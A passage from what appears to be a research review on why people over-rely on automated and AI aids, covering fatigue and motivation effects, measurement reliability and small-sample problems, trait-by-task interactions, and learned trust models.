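If some of the difference between people comes from their state at the time, changing that state should change how much they over-rely. Sleep loss does change it, but it reduces over-reliance, whereas one might expect an increase.

In one experiment, 32 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each worked one session by day and one between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the day session first. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students working by day followed it, but only one of the 16 working at night did.

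The tired students checked more carefully. At night, students spent an average of 22.7 seconds on a fault before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 seconds by day. They also looked at 97% of the readings they needed to confirm the diagnosis, compared with 92%. While taking this extra care, they responded more slowly to a secondary task and found the work more effortful.

The difference between seven and one explains about 19% of the variance in who followed the wrong diagnosis, more than any trait did in the larger studies. But the sample was small, and staying awake for 20 hours is a much bigger change than most operators experience from one shift to the next.

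The daytime students also differed in how thoroughly they checked the aid before it made a mistake. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 76% of the necessary readings over the session, and the other nine had looked at 95%. The seven also checked less as the session went on. So their carelessness began before the mistake, but we can't tell whether they would have been equally careless a week later.

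In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested whether time of day has a similar effect on people who have not been kept up all night. They used the same simulation with 49 people, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. Just before the aid's first wrong advice, the difference between the groups was *d* = 0.67, or about 10% of the variance.

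The early group also took more steps to check the wrong advice than the correct advice before it, while the afternoon group checked both equally. But checking helps only if the person can work out the right answer from what they see, and the early group was not significantly better at repairing the fault. Across both groups, on average, only 17% of people's repair attempts were correct when the aid was wrong.

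Tiredness may have the opposite effect on omission errors. Clegg and colleagues also gave people a set of simultaneous tasks without a diagnostic aid. People noticed a red warning light 64% of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m., though only when a joystick task was hardest. A tired operator might therefore be less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis but more likely to miss a problem that no aid has flagged.

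These experiments deliberately changed people's states. States vary less in most studies of over-reliance, where people take part at a time that suits them, but a participant's score still reflects their state that day as well as their traits. Fatigue from the task itself may work differently from lost sleep. Task fatigue may be one reason over-reliance rose during the experiment on guessing occupations, although growing familiarity with the AI could also explain the rise.

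### Motivation

Motivation is harder to classify, because it can be a passing state or a lasting habit. After both alien experiments, Swaroop and colleagues asked people how they had felt about the task. Converting their test statistics to correlations with being an over-relier gives:

| What people reported afterwards | 147 people | 526 people |
|---|---|---|
| Effort put into the task | −.21 | −.13 |
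| Feeling of having chosen to do the task | −.31 | −.28 |
| Pressure felt during the task | −.31 | −.09, not significant |

Over-reliers reported less effort and less choice in both experiments, whereas no personality trait was linked to over-reliance in both. The feeling of choice explains about 8% to 10% of the variance. Someone who feels that they are doing a task only because they have to is likely to take the quickest way through it, which is usually to accept the AI's answer.

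As with trust in the chatbot, though, the questions came after the behaviour, so people who had skipped the checking would truthfully report less effort, whatever their reason. Low reported effort could also reflect either a lasting trait or the occasion, since a person may never put much effort into paid online tasks or may just have been bored that afternoon.

### Testing the same people twice

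None of these experiments compares the same people's over-reliance on two different days. The sleep-loss experiment came closest. The researchers recorded how thoroughly the same students checked the same aid in two sessions a week apart. But they reported group averages, not whether the students who checked more carefully in one session also did so in the other. Each student also saw only one wrong diagnosis. Clegg and colleagues brought people back for a second session too, but gave them a different task without the aid.

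The strongest evidence of stability over time is still the three-month retest of the old complacency scale, which shows that people's opinions about automation persist but doesn't show whether their behaviour does.

If the correlation within a session is .60 and the true correlation a month apart is .25, as in the second row of the earlier table, a retest would need only about 45 returning participants to have an 80% chance of showing that the second is lower. Each person would need to see enough wrong recommendations to get a dependable score. Some of the recommendations should come from a different aid, because a trait has to carry over between situations.

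The harder problem is that the first session might change people. Someone who realises they accepted the AI's mistakes may check everything in the second session, and the people who over-relied most have the most mistakes to learn from. That would lower the correlation between the sessions even if people started with large and lasting differences. Giving no feedback until the end would reduce this effect, but some people would still notice their mistakes.

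## Could weak measures and small samples be hiding a trait effect?

A trait could have a large effect on over-reliance and still correlate weakly with it in an experiment, because researchers never observe the trait or the tendency to over-rely directly. They estimate the trait from a questionnaire score and the tendency from the number of wrong recommendations a person followed, and chance affects both measures. A real link can also easily miss statistical significance in a sample of 40 people.

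### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect of measurement error on a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

The true correlation is the one that two error-free measures would show. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest comes from error, which is unrelated to the other measure and so weakens the observed correlation. Psychologists call this attenuation.

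Suppose a trait truly correlates at .40 with the tendency to over-rely. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and the behavioural score one of .30, the experiment will show a correlation of about .40 × √(.80 × .30) = .20. The variance explained falls from 16% to about 4%.

Most of the loss in this example comes from the behavioural score. Making the questionnaire perfect and leaving the behavioural score unchanged would give a correlation of .22, while doing the reverse would give .36. Trait questionnaires are often fairly reliable (the old complacency scale had a three-month retest reliability of .87), so the more serious question is how well experiments measure over-reliance.

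### How many wrong recommendations a score needs

A score based on more trials is more reliable. Here a trial is one wrong recommendation, which a person either follows or doesn't. As trials accumulate, real differences between people add up in the same direction while luck partly cancels out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result:

reliability of *k* trials = *k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

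If a single trial has a reliability (*R*) of .10, five trials together have a reliability of .36 and twenty have .69.

The single-trial reliability for over-reliance is uncertain. The rough estimate from Skitka's flight simulation was about .22, with a plausible range from .1 to .5. The table shows what a true correlation of .40 would look like with a questionnaire of reliability .80:

| Wrong recommendations per person | Reliability if *R* = .10 | Observed correlation | Reliability if *R* = .22 | Observed correlation |
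|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .11 | .22 | .17 |
| 2 | .18 | .15 | .36 | .21 |
| 4 | .31 | .20 | .53 | .26 |
| 6 | .40 | .23 | .63 | .28 |
| 20 | .69 | .30 | .85 | .33 |

Most studies of automation bias belong in the first four rows. The students in the sleep-loss experiment each saw one wrong diagnosis, and the second alien experiment classified each person from only two probes. Skitka's students and the programming students each saw six wrong recommendations. Mishra and colleagues could score over-reliance only on listings where the AI was wrong, so they used only four of each person's 16 judgements.

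People can see fewer wrong verdicts than a study includes. The food study included four, but people looked at only 30% of all verdicts, so a typical person saw about one of the wrong ones. That may be why Mei and colleagues couldn't say whether buckpassers over-rely.

Planted errors also provide less information when a person can accept many of them at once. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people to complete three tasks with a chatbot that gave them false information. One task was to summarise a scientific article, with 11 planted errors, and another was to plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 20. Someone who pastes the chatbot's whole summary accepts most of its errors in a single action, so the 11 errors provide far less information than 11 separate decisions would.

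Good aids make the problem worse because they are rarely wrong. A person using an aid that is right 94% of the time has to work through more than 300 recommendations to see 20 wrong ones. An experimenter can make the aid wrong more often, but people may then stop trusting it, and the experiment no longer resembles the situation that worries employers.

Adding trials within one session averages out luck but not the effects of the day. In the earlier example, with a lasting variance of 100 and an occasion variance of 140, scores from two sessions a month apart would correlate at only 100/240, or .42, even if each session had unlimited trials.

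*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports a similar limit for other mental tasks. More than 250 people each completed a set of tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but some tasks may need more than one session before their scores are as stable as a trait.

### The reliability paradox

An experiment can produce a strong effect in nearly everyone and still be poor at ranking people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of students, 154 in all, and repeated them three weeks later at the same time of day. Most of the tasks had at least 600 trials. One was the Stroop task, in which people identify the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. They respond more slowly when the two colours differ. This effect appeared every time in a project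 that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories.

The table shows how consistently some of the measures ranked people across the two sessions. Where there are two figures, two groups did the task.

| Measure | Reliability over three weeks |
|---|---|
| Pressing a key when the rule is to hold back | .76 and .76 |
| Stroop slowdown | .60 and .66 |
| Slowdown from surrounding arrows that point the wrong way | .40 and .57 |
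| Slowdown when small numbers need a right-hand response | .22 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire (five parts) | .70 to .91 |

Experimenters want everyone to respond in the same way, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect, whereas trait researchers need people to differ. In the first group, a student's slowdown from the arrows typically varied by only about 15 milliseconds between the two sessions, but the students were so alike that even this reshuffled their ranking.

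The same thing can happen with automation bias. Suppose people's tendency to follow wrong recommendations has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If a typical person follows half of the wrong recommendations, one trial has a reliability of about .17 and six trials have about .56. If the recommendations are more tempting and a typical person follows 95% of them, reliability falls to about .07 for one trial and .33 for six. The task that produced more automation bias would therefore be a worse test of a trait effect. The 432 programming students, who accepted 86% of the flawed recommendations, were closer to the 95% case.

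The difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score alone. Liu and colleagues also asked people to rank survival items with and without the chatbot, and measured over-reliance as the difference between the two scores. This removes mistakes that people would have made alone, but it also removes real differences between people while keeping the random error in both scores. If each score has a reliability of .70 and they correlate at .50, the difference has a reliability of only .40.

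Researchers can reduce the problem by designing tasks differently. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with adjusted versions of such tasks, some of which ranked people reliably in under 100 trials. The equivalent for over-reliance would be to use wrong recommendations that about half of people follow.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

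Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, give two reasons why questionnaires often correlate weakly with behaviour that should reflect the same characteristic. Many behavioural measures are unreliable, and answering a questionnaire involves different mental processes from doing a task. Better measurement would help only with the first problem.

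*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* describes some differences between the two kinds of measure. Questionnaires ask how people usually behave, averaged over many situations, while tasks record one occasion and often measure how well people can do when they try. Someone might truthfully agree that they usually trust machines and still check an aid carefully for 20 minutes because a researcher has warned them that it makes mistakes.

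In that study of French students, questionnaires predicted behaviour and school results better than a behavioural task did. The best predictor was a questionnaire filled in by teachers, which researchers had expected to be the worst. None of the automation studies described so far asked a colleague or supervisor how carefully a person checks. In *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation*, Friedman and Banich (2019) dispute that questionnaires are better for studying differences between people, and argue that researchers need both questionnaires and tasks.

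### A test with 100 decisions per person

A study with many people and many trials can test whether noisy behavioural scores are hiding the effect of traits. The second study in Hass's *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (2019) comes closest. In it, 244 students looked at 100 photographs of skin and, for each one, either judged for themselves whether it showed cancer or let an automated aid decide. They chose before seeing the aid's answer and were shown the correct answer afterwards. The aid was right on 60 of the photographs, about as often as an earlier group of untrained students had been.

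Students let the aid decide on about 37% of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across students. If every student had the same 37% chance of doing so on each photograph, the standard deviation would have been about five points. Luck therefore accounts for very little of the difference between students, and the score's reliability within the session was about .98.

Personality explained almost none of this difference. Hass measured the Big Five, self-efficacy, risk-taking, desire for control, and three beliefs about what controls a person's life (the person, powerful others or chance). The eleven correlations with use of the aid ran from −.09 to .08, and none was significant. The strongest was for neuroticism, with a 95% confidence interval from −.22 to .03. Correcting for a questionnaire reliability of .80 would strengthen even a correlation of −.22 only to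 about −.24, or 6% of the variance.

The traits did correlate with attitudes. People who believed they control what happens to them scored higher on the trust items of the old complacency scale (*r* = .25), and scores on those items correlated with use of the aid at .16. If the belief affected use only through trust, it would correlate with use at .25 × .16 = .04, and the observed correlation was .05. The weak link between trust and use therefore explains why the belief had so little effect on use, without any need to assume measurement error.

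Hass concludes that user characteristics predicted trust attitudes but not use of the aid. That is true of the personality traits, but two measures of trust that students completed before the main task weakly predicted use. One was the complacency items. The other was a questionnaire about the aid, given after five practice photographs, which correlated with use at .14, or 2% of the variance. Trust measured after the task correlated with use at .62, so the behavioural score could show a strong link. As in the AI studies, though, that trust may have resulted from using the aid.

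One of Hass's questionnaires, a checklist of trust in automation, may have been faulty. It correlated at .42 with the complacency items in her first study, which had about 350 students, and at .00 in the second. Two similar groups of students are unlikely to differ that much, so the scoring may have differed between the studies.

The study is also a limited test of automation bias because it measured whether students let an aid decide, not whether they accepted wrong advice they could have checked. The aid was also poor, and trust in it fell during the task from 21.9 to 18.0 on a scale from 6 to 30. Because each student took part only once, the .98 includes the effects of that day. If much of the difference between students was temporary, their lasting tendencies could still be more strongly linked to personality than Hass found.

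### What small samples do to published results

A study needs about 47 people to have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) when the correlation is .40, and about 200 when it is attenuated to .20. Hedge and colleagues similarly report that detecting a true correlation of .30 takes 84 people with perfect measures and 239 if both measures have a reliability of .60, which researchers often call good.

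The table shows the smallest correlation that studies of different sizes have an 80% chance of detecting, and the true correlation that would produce it if the questionnaire had a reliability of .80 and the behavioural score had .40:

| People | Smallest observed correlation | True correlation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | .43 | .76 |
| 100 | .28 | .49 |
| 200 | .20 | .35 |
| 400 | .14 | .25 |
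| 800 | .10 | .17 |

The complacency experiments had 24 to 40 participants, so they could have missed almost any realistic trait effect. The AI studies with more than 400 participants were less likely to miss a large one.

Small samples can also make effects look too big. With 40 people, only correlations above about .31 are significant. If such studies find an average correlation of .20, about 23% of them will get a significant result, and the correlations in those will average about .39. Journals that publish mainly significant results would then report a link almost twice as strong as the one a larger study would find. Hedge and colleagues make the same point about noisy measures in general, which weaken correlations on average but can inflate published ones.

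Need for cognition fits this pattern, since its correlation fell from .37 in the small student study to .04 in the large one. Both studies used the same mix of recommendations, so a noisier behavioural score is unlikely to explain the drop. After correction for the reliabilities in the table, even the top of the larger study's confidence interval (.13) corresponds to a true correlation of only about .23.

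### Testing many traits at once

Researchers who test many traits will find some links by chance. If a study tests ten unrelated traits that have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A second study of the same traits has the same 40% chance, but any significant trait will probably be a different one. The chance that at least one of the ten is significant in both studies and in the same direction is about 1%.

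This is why a link that recurs matters more than a single significant result. Different traits were significant in each of the alien experiments, as we would expect if some of the links were due to chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the second experiment's result on open-minded thinking, because its *p*-value was below .001.

A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to find. When a study tests ten traits, a common correction requires a *p*-value below .005 instead of .05. Detecting a correlation of .20 then takes about 330 people instead of 200.

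### Narrow groups of people

A trait also correlates more weakly with behaviour in a group whose members have similar scores. Suppose a trait correlates at .40 with over-reliance in the general population, and an airline selects pilots whose scores vary only half as much. The correlation among the pilots would be about .21, even though the trait would have the same effect on each person.

Professions that select for ability or conscientiousness could hide the effects of those traits, because their members differ less in them. This is a weak explanation for the existing results, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices rather than professionals. Students might also be more alike than the general public, but Hedge and colleagues found that their students' task scores varied about as much as those of general samples.

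### How much of a trait effect this recovers

Correcting for measurement error raises every estimate, but often not by much. In the food study, coping styles explained 0.6% of the variance in how often people looked at the AI's verdicts. That looking score is based on ten opportunities and has a reliability of about .77. With a questionnaire reliability of .80, correcting for error in both measures raises the figure to about 1%.

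Corrections for unreliability are larger when people make only a few decisions, but they are also less certain. Suppose a study of 40 people finds a correlation of .20, with reliabilities of .80 and .30. The corrected estimate is .41, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −.24 to .98, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. When each person makes a single decision, as in the flood-barrier study, researchers can't estimate the reliability from the data.

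Measurement error weakens trait correlations, but *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that poor reliability also shrinks differences between groups. An experiment that gives two groups different displays will therefore underestimate the display's effect if the measure of over-reliance is noisy. If that measure had a reliability of .30, correcting for it would raise a display effect of *r* = .21 to about .36 and a trait correlation of .21 to about .38. Correcting for the questionnaire's error as well would raise the trait correlation to .43. Only that last correction favours traits, so noisy behavioural scores cannot explain why traits matter less than whether the advice is wrong.

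Correcting a correlation for measurement error does not make the questionnaire better at predicting what a person will do. If the true correlation is .40 and the observed one is .20, a manager who uses the questionnaire to pick out the people who will over-rely more in a session will be right 56 times in 100. Over a year of work, chance differences between sessions would average out, but the error in the questionnaire itself would remain. Its correlation with each person's overall tendency would therefore be at most .36, which would make the manager right 62 times in 100.

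A direct test of behaviour would do better. If the response to a single wrong recommendation has a reliability of .10, a test with 20 of them would correlate at about .83 with the tendency it measures, compared with .36 for the questionnaire. The two probes in the alien experiments worked on the same principle. Such a test would help an employer only if the tendency lasts beyond the day of the test and carries over to the aid people use at work.

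## Does the same trait work differently in different tasks?

Correcting a correlation for measurement error assumes that a trait has a single true link with over-reliance. The link may instead depend on the task. Agreeable people, for example, might follow an AI more readily than others when it is their only adviser, but less readily when it contradicts a colleague. Psychologists call this a trait-by-task interaction, or say that the task moderates the link, meaning it changes the link's strength or direction. If such interactions are common, a trait could matter a good deal in every task and still look irrelevant in a review that averages across tasks.

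### Szalma and Taylor's experiment

Szalma and Taylor (2011), in *Individual Differences In Response To Automation*, looked for interactions with all of the Big Five. Their 161 college students watched for threats in a simulation of an uncrewed ground vehicle, with automation to help them. Szalma and Taylor varied three features of the task:

- Demand: students monitored either two displays or four.
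- Reliability: the automation was either 75% or 95% reliable.
- Adaptiveness: the automation was either well matched or badly matched to changes in the task's demands.

The study then related each trait to performance, workload, stress and coping. Demand influenced these outcomes most. The automation's reliability and adaptiveness affected workload and stress only in combination with traits. In general, the link between a trait and an outcome depended on at least one feature of the task.

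Neuroticism was linked to poorer performance in some conditions but not others, and generally to higher workload and stress. The other four traits were generally linked to lower workload and stress. However, extraversion and agreeableness were linked to more worry, frustration or avoidant coping (dealing with stress by avoiding the problem) in some conditions and less in others. Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, adds that extraverts reported more frustration when demand was low than when it was high, perhaps because they like stimulation.

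All these changes of direction were in how students felt or coped, not in how they used the automation. Extraversion had no significant link with performance. The only result on reliance that Taylor mentions is that students higher in neuroticism were less likely to agree with the aid when it was right. They may have distrusted the aid, in which case they should also have followed its wrong advice less often. They may just as easily have been worse at recognising threats, in which case they might have followed its wrong advice more often.

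### How opposite effects average out

Suppose that agreeableness correlates at +.30 with over-reliance in a task where the AI is the only adviser, and at −.25 in a task where the AI contradicts human experts. One group of 100 people does the first task and another 100 do the second. If average over-reliance and its spread are the same in both tasks, the results look like this:

| | *r* | Variance explained | High scorers in the more over-reliant half |
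|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the only adviser | +.30 | 9% | 30 of 50 |
| AI contradicts experts | −.25 | 6% | 21 of 50 |
| Both tasks pooled | +.025 | 0.06% | 51 of 100 |

A researcher who pools the tasks gets the average of the two correlations, (.30 − .25)/2 = .025, and concludes that agreeableness doesn't matter. Adding an interaction to the statistical model recovers what the average hides:

over-reliance = .025 × trait + .275 × trait × task

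Here over-reliance and the trait are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the task is coded +1 for the first task and −1 for the second. The effect of the trait is .025 + .275 = .30 in the first task and .025 − .275 = −.25 in the second. The interaction explains .275², or 7.6%, of the variance, more than 100 times as much as the trait does on its own.

A meta-analysis of many such tasks would also average close to zero, but the correlations would vary widely. In studies of 100 people, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about .10. If the true correlation were .30 in half the studies and −.25 in the other half, the standard deviation would be about .29. The Air Force estimate for extraversion fits this pattern, with an average near zero and a wide confidence interval, but a few small studies would produce the same result without any interaction. In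 the same meta-analysis, the correlation for conscientiousness changed sign between tasks, though the negative correlation was tiny.

A trait's opposite effects in different tasks can cancel out only in a study with more than one task, and most of the studies of people taking advice from AI used only one. For instance, Mei and colleagues found almost no link between coping styles and looking at the AI's verdicts in their food quiz, and a reversal in some other task cannot have diluted that result. The two alien experiments used the same task, so a change of task cannot explain why different traits were significant in each. Interactions between trait and task could explain conflicting results between studies, but they don't explain weak correlations within each study well.

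### Whether behaviour carries over between situations

Personality psychologists have argued about this problem since 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. He noted that personality tests correlate weakly with behaviour, and argued that people behave less consistently across situations than the idea of a trait implies. He drew partly on research from the 1920s by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was dishonest in one situation was only slightly more likely than others to be dishonest in another. By the same reasoning, a nurse who accepts every drug alert at work might question the sat-nav on the way home.

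Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists were expecting too much of single acts, because one act, like one exam question, is a poor measure of a person. When he compared people's behaviour and feelings on two single days, the correlations were usually low, but they became high when he averaged over many days.

His argument would apply to automation if the trait had a similar effect on how people use every aid. Suppose over-reliance on any one aid correlates at .20 with over-reliance on any other, and a questionnaire correlates at .15 with over-reliance on each. The correlation between the questionnaire and a person's average over *k* aids is:

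.15 × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × .20))

For ten aids this is .28, so the variance explained rises from about 2% to 8%. A trait that looks negligible in every experiment could therefore predict fairly well who over-relies most on automation over a career.

Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982 by separating two kinds of averaging. Averaging over repeated occasions of the same kind shows that a student who is punctual for lectures this month will probably be punctual next month, but not that the student hands in essays on time. When they averaged repeated observations of college students' conscientious behaviour, each behaviour was fairly stable over time, but the correlations between different behaviours averaged only about .13.

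Averaging across aids also helps little when a trait's effect changes direction. In the agreeableness example, averaging over ten aids, five of each kind, would raise the pooled correlation only from .025 to about .05, under the same assumption about how the aids correlate. Employers also usually want to know about a person's bias with one particular aid, and the person's average over ten others is a weak guide to that.

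Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that people may be consistent in which situations bring out a behaviour. One operator might over-rely whenever she is hurried but never when the aid contradicts her own reading. Another might do the opposite, yet over-rely just as often on average. To find such patterns, researchers would have to observe each person several times in each of several tasks. None of the experiments on over-reliance described so far did this.

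### Situations that leave little room for traits

Traits may also affect behavior only where people have a real choice. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, so personality predicts little about who will stop, but cautious and impatient drivers behave differently at an amber light. Mischel called situations like the red light strong and those like the amber light weak. A cockpit procedure that requires two pilots to confirm an engine fire on separate instruments is a strong situation.

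This idea can easily become circular if a situation is called strong because everyone behaved alike, and its strength is then used to explain why they did. For example, virtually all the pilots who saw a false fire message shut down an engine, but no rule required them to act on the message alone. Testing the idea requires a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the behaviour. Rustin Meyer and colleagues (2009) used ratings of how much different occupations constrain workers, and found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in the less constrained ones. In a review from the same year, William Cooper and Michael Withey concluded that there was surprisingly little direct evidence for the general claim.

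Students who could let an aid judge photographs of skin had plenty of freedom and varied widely in how often they let it decide, but none of the eleven personality measures predicted how often they did so. Strong situations therefore can't explain the weakest trait results in research on automation.

### General attitudes and single decisions

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) that an attitude predicts a behaviour well only when the two match in action, target, context and time. An attitude should therefore predict behaviour that is as general or as specific as the attitude itself.

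Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard illustrated the rule in 1979 by asking women about birth control and later checking whether they had used the pill during the following two years. The closer the question was to the behaviour, the better it predicted it:

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
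| Using birth control pills in the next two years | .57 |

Questionnaires on propensity to trust resemble the first row. Suppose a researcher uses the item "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" to predict whether a doctor accepts one wrong dose from one prescribing system. The item is about trusting machines in general, over years and in every kind of setting, whereas the outcome is accepting one program's recommendation within a few seconds in a busy clinic. Ajzen and Fishbein's rule therefore implies a low correlation. The same item might better predict how many of the automated systems in a person's life they use without checking.

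The rule has weaker support in research on automation than in research on attitudes. These are the studies with a general measure and a more specific one for the same people and the same outcome:

| Outcome | General measure | *r* | More specific measure | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated checking (475 online workers) | Old complacency scale | −.08 | Attitude to monitoring automation | −.38 |
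| Letting the aid decide (244 students) | Trust items of the old complacency scale | .16 | Trust in this aid after five practice photographs | .14 |
| Appropriate reliance (432 students) | Need for cognition | .04 | Confidence in programming | .02 |

Of the three comparisons, only the one by Merritt and colleagues favours the specific measure, and it measured what people said they would do. The other two recorded behaviour, and in those the specific measure did no better. (The −.38 from Merritt and colleagues is the correlation; the −.42 in their abstract is a regression coefficient.)

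The evidence on task-related confidence and knowledge is also mixed. In Prinzel's study, confident students caught more failures, but the margin was implausibly large. In the used-car experiment, self-rated knowledge of car prices explained less than 1% of the variance in whether people rejected a wrong recommendation.

Matching the survey question to the behavior is harder for automation bias than for contraception because people don't know which recommendations are wrong. A researcher can ask how much someone trusts an aid or how willing they are to accept its advice, but a person who accepts more advice will accept more correct advice and more wrong advice. Confidence helps only if the person can tell correct advice from wrong advice.

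A more specific measure may also no longer measure a trait. Holthausen argues in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* that general measures of trust should give way to more specific ones, and developed a questionnaire about trust in automated driving in a given situation. This questionnaire fits a driver's next decision better than one about machines in general. But it measures what Hoff and Bashir call situational trust, which can change from one junction to the next. If it predicts behaviour well, that supports Ajzen and Fishbein's rule but is weak evidence about lasting differences between people.

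### Interactions that researchers predicted in advance

After an experiment, it is easy to find an interaction between a trait and a feature of the task, and a reason for it. The workload and stress questionnaires that Taylor used in 2012 give nine scores, including frustration and worry. If a study tests whether each of five traits interacts with each of three task features on each score, there are 135 possible interactions. Even if none were real, about seven would be significant at the 5% level. Someone could then explain almost any of these by saying that extraverts like stimulation or that anxious people dislike change.

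In *Individual differences in human-technology interaction*, Szalma (2009) complained that researchers who design equipment usually assume a generic operator and treat the variation between people as error. But he also wrote that research on individual differences "should not and need not be atheoretical and opportunistic". He wanted researchers to use theories of motivation, emotion and personality to predict which people should struggle with which tasks.

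In his 2012 dissertation, Taylor had students steer a simulated robot vehicle along a route, look for armed enemies in its video feed, and watch a map for changes. Some had automation that drove the vehicle, and others had a beep that signalled each change on the map. The help was either always on or adaptive, switching on when demand rose and off when it fell. Taylor predicted that people high in neuroticism would benefit less from adaptive help, because they cope badly with changing conditions, and that extraverts would benefit more.

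Neither prediction held for any measure of performance. The analysis included only 60 students, and Taylor had chosen the sample size to detect the effects of the automation, which he expected to be much larger than those of personality. Detecting a reversal in a correlation from +.30 to −.25 with 80% power would take about 50 people in each of two separate groups, and detecting a change from .30 to .10 would take about 360 in each. Taylor blames the small sample. He also suggests that neuroticism may do less harm when automation is very reliable, as it was in his experiment, where it never made a mistake. The experiment therefore could not have tested automation bias, since there was no wrong advice to follow.

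One result from 2011 did recur. Students higher in neuroticism were worse at telling threats from harmless people, with a correlation of about −.27 (*p* = .044). But this link was direct and held across conditions, rather than being an interaction, and the automation did not help with that part of the task.

Other tests of how traits interact with task demands did not involve automation, and their results conflict. *The Joint Effect Of Task Characteristics And Extraversion* (2012) varied how fast events appeared and how many displays people had to watch for signals. As expected, extraversion moderated the effects on performance, overall workload, distress and engagement. It had no significant link with worry, one of the outcomes for which the direction of its link had changed in Szalma and Taylor's experiment.

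In *REVELIO* (2025), people did a memory task at several levels of difficulty. None of the Big Five traits correlated substantially with how much their workload ratings rose from the easiest level to the hardest. *Personality Traits Moderate the Effect of Workload Sources on Perceived Workload* includes a more direct check on extraversion and agreeableness, the two traits that changed direction in 2011. Police officers gave several thousand ratings of the workload of four kinds of task. The interaction with task had an *F* of 0.49 for extraversion and 0.07 for agreeableness, where chance alone gives a value of about 1. The moderation in the title concerns the sources of workload, such as time pressure and physical effort.

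Taylor suggests that a system could keep an extraverted operator busier than an introverted one, based on the 2011 result on frustration. That experiment could have turned up many interactions, so this one may be due to chance. Even if it is real, it concerns how pleasant people find the work, and less frustrated operators may not notice the aid's errors any sooner.

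## Is reliance better treated as a learned behaviour?

Traits may predict over-reliance only weakly because people mostly learn how far to rely on an aid by using it. On this account, a person starts with a belief about how often the aid is right, revises it as the aid succeeds and fails, and relies on the aid when they think it will do better than they would. A trait such as propensity to trust could raise or lower the starting belief, but the aid's record would gradually outweigh it. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, dispositional trust would matter less as learned trust developed.

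### Trust against self-confidence

The account grew out of experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) let operators run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers, and had them rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and his doctoral supervisor, Neville Moray, concluded that people generally use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) add in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* that people often do without automation when their self-confidence is higher.

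Lee and Moray published a model of this in 1994. In words, it was:

use of automation now = *a* × use just before + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *c* × the operator's own bias + leftover

The model explained 61% to 87% of the variance in how much operators used each of three controllers, far more than any trait explains in the AI studies. Part of that comes from the model's first term, because operators tended to carry on as they were, and part from each operator's own bias towards manual or automatic control, which the ratings did not capture. So the model behind the learning account still includes a difference between people that trust and self-confidence do not explain.

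Later tests of the rule are mixed. In Patton's (2023) *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, people managed a simulated warehouse in one experiment and looked for hostile ships in two others. In all three, people whose trust was high relative to their self-confidence used the automation more. Making the warehouse task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used the automation, so the rule would not have predicted a change in use.

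In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) found less support. In the study, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. How they used and monitored the screener was linked to their trust in it and liking for it, but not to confidence in their own ability, either alone or in combination with trust. Conscientiousness and extraversion made no significant difference.

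Another early result failed when it was retested. In 1996 Bonnie Muir and Moray, who also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, they found, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry for the study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, which lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2021, and classes that attempt as failed.

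### Dispositional and history-based trust

*Not all trust is created equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008) distinguishes dispositional trust, which people bring to a machine, from history-based trust, which they build on its record. As Gallimore and colleagues summarise the results, dispositional trust and extraversion were related to people's trust in the automation, particularly early on, before they had much else to judge it by. Gallimore and colleagues also cite research in which propensity to trust matters most when people have little other information.

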